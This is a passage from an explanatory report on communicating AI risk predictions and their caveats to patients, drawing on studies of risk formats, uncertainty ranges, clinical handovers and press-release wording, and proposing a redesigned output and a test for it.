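The format also affects decisions. Farmer and colleagues cite a study with hypothetical scenarios in which 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read about its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% did when they read about it in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% when they saw the absolute reduction. Among patients, the shares were 90% and 67%.

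Giving the starting risk and the relative change together isn't enough, because the client still has to do the arithmetic. In the first of those studies, only 28% of respondents could work out the absolute benefit from the two. Some people take "a 50% increase" on a 10% risk to mean 60% instead of 15%.

### Choosing a comparison

An absolute risk can still be hard to judge by itself. Suppose 35 in 100 people aged 84 die within five years. The 84-year-old's risk of 30 in 100 would then be slightly below average for their age, even though the doctor called it "high". Comparing the patient's chances with and without the operation would be more useful for the decision about surgery, but the tool doesn't estimate those.

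Comparisons with other people can also mislead. A patient who learns that their risk is below average might ignore it, although an average risk may be well worth reducing. Vromans and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether to give patients such comparisons. In one of the larger studies in Walsh and colleagues' review, patients received their risk of heart disease alongside the risk for people of the same age and sex. These patients were more likely to reach their cholesterol targets, but those at high risk tended to become upset and pay less attention to the comparison.

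### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100, with some colored in. For the 84-year-old, 30 of the 100 figures would be colored in, and the patient could also see the other 70.

Fairly good evidence supports adding pictures to numbers. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that graphics help people calculate the difference between two risks. In one highly credible study, people more accurately answered questions about how many patients a drug affected when they saw the figures in icon arrays than when they saw them in text or a table. Ancker and colleagues found that people remember a risk better when the icons look like people than when they are plain blocks.

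*Too Worried to Judge* compared icons with written frequencies in two scenarios about test results, one on breast cancer and one on high blood pressure. Readers found the icons easier, with average difficulty ratings of 3.0 and 2.9, against 4.1 and 3.7 for the text. The probability of illness after the test differed between the scenarios, and readers who saw icons rated the two probabilities 1.3 points apart. The 0.5-point gap in ratings among those who read text wasn't statistically significant.

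Icon arrays that show only the affected people change how large a risk seems, according to *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, by Ancker, Benda and colleagues. If the 84-year-old were shown only 30 dark figures, the picture would leave out the 70 people who survive. Icon arrays also take some effort to read, which could be a problem in a hurried appointment.

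### Ranges and vague warnings

A tool or a professional can express doubt about an estimate with a range, such as "30%, but it could be anywhere from 18% to 45%", or with a vague warning, such as "this figure is uncertain". Professionals may fear that clients will trust them less if they do either. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such statements reduce trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, some saw a figure with a range, and others saw a figure with a note that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

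The table gives the combined effects, compared with the figure alone. The unit is the standard deviation, which reflects how much people's answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Range | Vague warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

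The range made people somewhat less sure of the number and barely affected their trust in whoever produced it. The warning reduced both more. In a further test, 1,531 readers of a live BBC story each saw one of three versions of an unemployment figure. Those who saw the figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought it slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians no less. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, so a doctor who says "an estimated 30%" probably conveys no doubt.

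In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

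Those figures describe the present, while most AI risk scores are predictions. Kerr and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. This time, the range did not significantly lower trust in either the number or its source. But it didn't make the forecast seem less certain either, so trust may have stayed the same partly because readers didn't notice the uncertainty.

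But Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In older research on environmental risks that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

A format can preserve clients' trust in a figure without accurately conveying its uncertainty. These experiments mostly asked how certain and trustworthy a number seemed, and did not test whether people could use the range to make decisions. One result suggests that they might struggle. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. A patient might therefore react to "18% to 45%" much as they would to "28% to 32%".

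A range can help a client who would choose differently at its two ends, if the professional explains what each end means. The doctor could tell the 84-year-old, "If your risk is really 18 in 100, the operation looks worthwhile. If it's 45, you may not live long enough to benefit." Without an explanation, a range can confuse people. Van der Bles and colleagues describe small focus groups on breast screening in which a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information. More-educated women accepted it more readily and generally wanted patients to see it.

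An AI tool's overall accuracy doesn't show how much data supports an individual prediction. In *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) built a simple model of heart disease that was right for 92% of test patients. It could label two people "low risk" based on data from 1,519 past patients for one and only 19 for the other. If a doctor tells both of them that the tool is "92% accurate", the second gets far too much reassurance. Sivaprasad and Reiter know of no research on how to convey in words both the model's accuracy and the amount of data behind a prediction. There is little research on communicating uncertainty in general, and only five of the 218 findings in Ancker and colleagues' review concern ways of showing it.

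### Clients who struggle with numbers

*Numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers, still matters when the format is better. In the experiment where counts raised correct answers from 14% to 39%, people who answered correctly tended to have higher numeracy scores, whichever format they saw.

People may understand risks better when they have less to compare at once. A summary of numeracy research by the CDC, the American public health agency, describes a study in which participants considered cancer treatments either one at a time or all together. Everyone understood the risks better when considering one treatment at a time, and women with low numeracy also responded more to how much each treatment would reduce their risk. A professional can easily present options this way in conversation, use whole numbers, keep the same denominator and do any subtraction for the client.

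Better understanding may not change what people choose. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* tested five ways of describing breast cancer treatment on women with low and high health literacy (the ability to understand and use health information). Women who saw the probabilities as a picture rated the risk of hormone treatment at 6.4 on average, while those who saw no probabilities rated it at 7.3. But the format had no significant effect on which treatment the women said they would choose.

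Even a tool that uses several good formats can leave patients confused. Sivaprasad and Reiter examined feedback on a public calculator that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. It displays a percentage, a graph and a sentence such as "out of 100 couples having 1 cycle, approximately 35 would have a baby". Of the 37 patients who gave feedback, 24% said they didn't understand their results. Patients most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them, given something about their health that the calculator didn't include. A professional who knows the patient and the tool's limits might be able to answer that question, but a different format couldn't.

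### When the client hears the figure instead of reading it

Nearly all of these experiments tested people who read the figures themselves. Many participants could probably look back at the figures while answering, though Ancker and colleagues found that published studies often don't make this clear. A patient in a consultation may hear a number only once, during a conversation about something frightening. An icon array can't be spoken, so it helps only if the doctor shows the patient the screen or hands over a copy.

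A professional can also undo a good format by rewording the figures. A doctor who reads "19 in 100 without treatment, 9 in 100 with it" might tell the patient that the treatment "halves the risk", which is shorter and sounds more impressive. The patient then has no more information than the BBC readers who saw only "50%". "It cuts the risk by 10%" would be worse, because a patient could think the risk falls from 19 in 100 to about 17 in 100.

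A doctor who sees both absolute risks can restate them in any form. If the screen shows only "50% lower risk", the doctor can't work out the absolute figures from it and has to look them up. A good on-screen format therefore makes a faithful explanation possible, but whether the patient hears one depends on the doctor.

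## How to keep caveats attached to an answer

Hospitals face a similar problem when one doctor or nurse hands patients over to the next at a change of shift. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues had doctors pass on information about 12 simulated patients through five handovers in a row. When the doctors only spoke, 2.5% of the information remained after the last handover. When the listeners also took notes, 85.5% remained. With a printed sheet containing all the information, 99% remained.

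A client usually gets the output after one retelling, not five. If the doctors lost the same share each time, those who only spoke kept about 48% of the information at each handover, and those who took notes kept about 97%. The figure for speech is probably too low for a consultation about one person, because these doctors had to remember 12. The 99% for the sheet overstates how well it communicates, because a sheet can be passed on five times without anyone reading it.

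Later studies found smaller benefits. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* tested a fixed structure for spoken handovers. Fifteen minutes after a handover, physicians remembered 16% more key information than physicians had before the change. Among the changes reviewed in *Daily handover in surgery*, standardized electronic documents were most often associated with improvement. But staff maintained more than half of them by hand, so someone still had to copy the information correctly. *Effectiveness of different nursing handover styles for ensuring continuity of information* (Smeulers, Lucas and Vermeulen, 2014) concluded that the best method for nurses remained uncertain and recommended combining structured documents with face-to-face conversation.

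Conversation helps partly because the listener can ask questions, which a client who gets only a printed sheet cannot do. In *How isolation of key information and allowing clarifying questions (2021)*, 80 medical students received case histories, and only some could ask for clarification. Those students wrote better reports and suggested more accurate diagnoses, though their handovers took longer.

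### Writing an output for someone who will pass it on

The table lists ways to help a caveat reach the client. None of them seems to qualify as "tested in relays", which would mean that professionals passed on an AI output and researchers checked what clients then understood about its limits.

| Design | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate versions for professional and client | Untested | None that compares them with a single version |
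| Caveat inside the sentence it limits | Inferred from related evidence | Press releases and news stories |
| Caveat stated as an action | Untested | Interviews, and handovers that suggest a weakness |
| Doubt marked on the specific claim | Inferred from related evidence | Members of the public checking AI answers |
| Sheet or message that reaches the client unchanged | Inferred from related evidence | Clinical handovers and chains of written messages |
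| Client explains the advice back | Inferred from related evidence | Handovers that allowed questions |
| On-screen reminder to mention the caveat | Inferred from related evidence | Voice messages about forecasts |

The first design shows a short statement written for the client beside the details meant for the professional. A doctor who has to come up with an explanation during an appointment may just say "you're high risk". With this design, the doctor can read the statement aloud or print it, and still has the details needed to answer questions.

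The two versions could contradict each other, especially if a language model writes the client's version from scratch each time. Models that rewrote clinical documents for patients stated many uncertain findings as definite. A fixed template that takes its figures and caveats from the same record as the professional's version would be safer. Doctors might also read only the client's version because it is shorter, and then be unable to explain where the range came from.

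A caveat in its own sentence is easier to lose, because the professional can drop that sentence without changing anything else. If the screen displays "30% is a rough estimate at 84, because we tested few people over 80", the doctor has to rewrite the sentence to remove the doubt.

The best evidence on this comes from journalism. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases about health research. For randomly chosen releases, they suggested one or both of these changes:

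- wording the main claim to match the evidence, such as "drinking wine *may* increase cancer risk" for an observational study
- adding a separate statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect

The press offices accepted about 60% of the suggestions of each kind. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

| | News stories with a matching main claim | News stories with a statement about cause and effect |
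|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the release to get this change | 62% | 15% |
| They did not | 60% | 10% |
| The published release contained it | 67% | 20% |
| It did not | 39% | Almost none |

The first two rows compare the groups as randomly assigned, and neither difference is statistically significant. These differences may understate the effect of the wording, because many releases in the comparison groups were already cautious. The last two rows show what journalists did with the releases they actually received, but other differences between the releases may have contributed to those results.

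Even when a release contained a separate statement, four in five stories left it out. Including the caution in the main claim was associated with a rise of 28 percentage points in matching claims, compared with 20 points for the separate statement. These figures don't prove that putting the caution in the main claim works better, partly because a "matching" claim could also be a firm one based on a real experiment. A developer could sensibly put the caution in the main claim and also state it separately.

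Journalists seem to copy the strength of the wording they are given. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, looked at releases from medical and science journals. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 80% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 26% when it didn't. Across a larger set that included university releases, the odds of a caveat in a story were over nine times as high if the release had one. Caveats did not reduce coverage, so including them seems to have done the press offices little harm. These findings may not carry over to doctors, who, unlike journalists, can see how a patient is reacting and decide to soften the message.

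The word "may" also has limits, because a client who reads it learns that there is some doubt but not what the doubt is about. A patient of 50 could need a different explanation from a patient of 84.

### Turning a caveat into something to do

A caveat can give the doctor a task, such as "Assess frailty before deciding about surgery," where "Tested on few patients over 80" would leave the doctor to decide what follows. Di Palma and colleagues recommend linking each unresolved uncertainty to an agreed response, a person responsible for it, and a date or change in symptoms that would prompt a review. The interviews about the postpartum depression tool support this idea, since a score alone left people unsure what to do.

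The action must be able to reduce the doubt. "Repeat the test before deciding" makes sense for a blood test that varies from day to day, but running the 84-year-old's details through the same program again would give 30% again.

Professionals may not pass on actions any more reliably than warnings. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* reports on 38 observed handovers between pediatricians in training, who spoke face to face and also used a structured written format. The most common lapse, found in 12 handovers, was failing to plan for what might happen next. Ten handovers included incorrect information.

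Clients can also learn what will be done without learning why. Ji and Wang imagine a pregnant woman whose risk rating rises from "moderate" to "high", leading to weekly visits and an extra scan. Her doctors may intend these to reassure her, but she could take them as confirmation that something is wrong. A patient who hears only "we need more tests" might reasonably conclude that the first result was bad, when the real reason is that it was unreliable.

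### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

An AI's answer can contain a well-established fact and a guess in the same paragraph. A professional can't tell which is which from one confidence score for the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in smaller parts of an answer helps.

In one study, 192 Americans with degrees but no medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before answering. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The rest saw no sign of uncertainty.

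| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Uncertain words in red | 73% | 65% |

None of the markings made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because everything without a highlight looked safe. The highlights also showed the model's confidence in each word, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may have low confidence in the word "drug" because "medicine" would also fit, yet have high confidence in the wrong dose.

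People who saw scores for each step checked less often than people who saw no marking. They opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The drop may have been partly selective, because they searched for only 16% of the questions the AI had answered correctly but 34% of those it had got wrong. The second figure is about the same as the overall rate without any marking, so they may mostly have skipped checks they didn't need. Their accuracy still didn't improve, possibly because the model's scores were often overconfident.

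A professional who knows the subject might use the marks better than these participants did. But a red highlight is lost when a doctor gives the answer aloud, and it may disappear when someone copies the text into an email. A caveat in words, such as "the dose is the part to check", would stay with the answer in both cases.

### Having the client explain it back

In *teach-back*, the professional asks the client to explain the advice in their own words, corrects any misunderstanding and asks again. Di Palma and colleagues recommend using it to check how clear the explanation was, not to test the patient. It would probably have caught the mistake of the woman who described her 6% risk as "1 in 6".

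People seldom summarize what they have heard unless prompted. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* examined simulated handovers with 30 hospital doctors in Geneva. Almost half of the essential information was missing, and the receiving doctors almost never gave a summary. If doctors rarely do this with colleagues, patients are unlikely to volunteer a summary to a doctor.

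Teach-back compares the client's understanding with what the professional said. If the doctor never mentioned that the tool was weak for people over 80, the patient can repeat the explanation accurately and neither will notice that anything is missing. The AI output could prevent this by including a question for the doctor to ask, such as "What makes this estimate less certain for you?" A doctor who had forgotten the caveat would then notice the omission. Clients can also repeat a phrase without understanding it, so asking how they would explain the result to their family may reveal more than asking what the doctor said.

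### An AI that both sides consult

An AI system could also help the professional and the client understand each other. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a messaging system studied with eight health professionals and 20 patients. After an appointment, a patient can ask CLEAR to put instructions into simpler language and help draft questions. The professional gets a summary of the patient's concerns and replies to them.

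CLEAR is meant for clinics where a professional may see 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each. Patients found it easier to ask the AI "basic" questions than to ask a busy clinician, and said they were more confident that they understood their care. Professionals said they needed less preparation. A patient who went home puzzled by "18 to 45 out of 100" could therefore work out what to ask before the next visit.

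People can come to treat a summary as the authoritative record even though it omits detail or doubt, which Gong and colleagues call "narrative stabilization". Suppose CLEAR condensed the 84-year-old's appointment to "30% five-year mortality risk, patient hesitant about surgery". A second doctor reading that weeks later might not know that the figure was uncertain or that the first doctor planned to check the patient's strength. The patient might read the same summary and think the matter was settled.

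The study relied on participants' reports and did not measure how many caveats were kept, so it can't show whether CLEAR increases fidelity. A safer summary would link to the original output and list open questions separately. Neither the patient nor the doctor should have to accept the summary as final.

### Sending the output straight to the client

The simplest way to stop a professional from dropping a caveat is to give the client the output itself. In the experiment with chains of written messages, people who could reread the original documents distorted far less of the information, though they kept much of the negative tone. A printed sheet also lets a client check a figure they heard only once.

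If the sheet replaces a professional's involvement, nobody corrects the tool's mistakes or adds information it lacks, such as how hard the 84-year-old finds it to get out of a chair. How much this matters depends on how well professionals do that job. Suppose a tool produces 100 outputs, each with an important caveat, and ten of the outputs also contain an error. Professionals catch four of the errors but leave out half of the caveats.

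| How clients get the output | Errors that reach them | Caveats that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 10 | 0 |
| From a professional's explanation | 6 | 50 |
| From both | 6 | 0 |

In this example, the professional's explanation is better than direct delivery only if an error does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a missing caveat. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but it is less likely for a risk estimate where the usual error is a few percentage points and the caveat is that the figure may not apply at all.

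Giving clients both looks best if, as the last row assumes, they read the sheet and professionals check just as carefully when they know the client will get one. The sheet might also contradict the doctor. If it gives 30% and the doctor has said "closer to 45", the patient needs to know that the doctor adjusted the figure for a reason. Professionals should therefore be able to write corrections on the sheet, with an explanation, and to withhold it if it is wrong, but not to delete a caveat without leaving a record. Some patients don't want a number, so the doctor should ask before handing the sheet over.

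### The 84-year-old's result, rewritten

The original screen showed only the 30%, the interval and the note about age. A redesigned version needs a little more detail. Suppose that only 60 of the 8,000 patients in the developers' test were over 80, and that the interval came from patients of all ages with similar scores. The doctor's version could be:

> This patient's estimated risk of death within five years is 30%. The estimate is rough at age 84 because only 60 of our 8,000 test patients were over 80. The range is 18% to 45%, based on patients of all ages with similar scores, and this patient's risk could be outside it. The estimate does not include frailty, mobility or the effect of surgery, and the tool does not compare having the operation with not having it. The clinician should assess frailty before deciding, and should not recommend or rule out surgery on this figure alone. They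 should also tell the patient why the figure is rough at 84 and what they will do about it, then ask, "How would you explain this result to your family?"

The patient would get this version, on paper or in a message:

> We used a computer program to estimate your chances over the next five years. Out of 100 people with similar details, it expects about 70 to be alive and about 30 to have died. Nobody can tell which group you will be in.
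>
> These numbers are rough for someone aged 84, because the program's makers tested it on few people over 80. The number who die could be as low as 18 or as high as 45, or even outside that range.
>
> The program doesn't know how strong you are or how well you get around. It also can't tell you whether the operation would help. Your doctor will check your strength before you decide together.
>
> Dr. \_\_\_\_ will go through the results with you on \_\_\_\_. Your doctor's corrections or comments: \_\_\_\_

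If the doctor has time for only one caveat, it should be "That's a rough figure at your age, because they tested the program on few people over 80, so we'll check your strength before deciding."

The warning about age matters more than the interval, because a patient who hears only "18 to 45" could think the doctor knows how large the error could be. The patient also needs the interval if it could change their choice, and the doctor can find that out only by asking.

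The doctor's version includes the frailty assessment, rather than a suggestion to run the program again, because the assessment gives the doctor separate evidence about this patient. It won't fix the tool's lack of data on older people. The line that begins "Tell the patient" copies the on-screen reminder that worked in the experiment with spoken forecasts. The redesign as a whole is untested, and a doctor with five minutes may find even this version too long.

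### A test that developers could run

Developers could test before release whether a caveat reaches the client, without waiting for a large clinical trial. The test would need professionals to pass on the AI's answers and volunteers to play the clients. Actors with a script wouldn't work, because the test depends on what the clients come to believe.

1. Write down what a client should understand from the output, including which caveats could change the decision.
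2. Make two versions that differ only in one caveat. In one, the developers tested the tool on few people over 80. In the other, they tested it on thousands.
3. Give each professional one version at random, in either the old or the new design, and record the conversation with the client.
4. Ask the client, in private, what the risk is, how far off it could be, why it might not apply to them and what should happen next. Ask again a week later.
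5. Check the recording to see whether the professional mentioned the caveat.

Comparing the recording with the client's answers would show where a caveat disappeared. If the doctor never said it, the output needs a better reminder or clearer wording. If the doctor said it and the client didn't understand it, the client's version needs revising.

Comparing the two versions also shows how much of the caveat got through. Suppose clients who receive a full and careful explanation rate their confidence in the 30% figure at 70 out of 100 when the developers tested thousands of older people, and at 40 when they tested few. The caveat then lowers confidence by 30 points. If clients who heard about the result from a doctor give ratings of 60 and 54, the caveat lowered their confidence by 6 points, or 20% of its full effect. Researchers used a similar method to measure the loss of reliability in retold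 forecasts.

Some outputs should contain a deliberate error, to measure how often professionals correct the tool. Others should be for younger patients to whom the caveat about age doesn't apply. Without these, a design that makes every client doubt every figure would score well. The study should also add one group of clients who get only the sheet and another who get the sheet and a conversation, which would replace the invented figures for direct delivery with real ones.

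Professionals who know they are being recorded will probably explain more carefully than usual, so the results would be a best case. If a caveat rarely reaches clients even then, developers shouldn't expect it to reach patients in a busy clinic.
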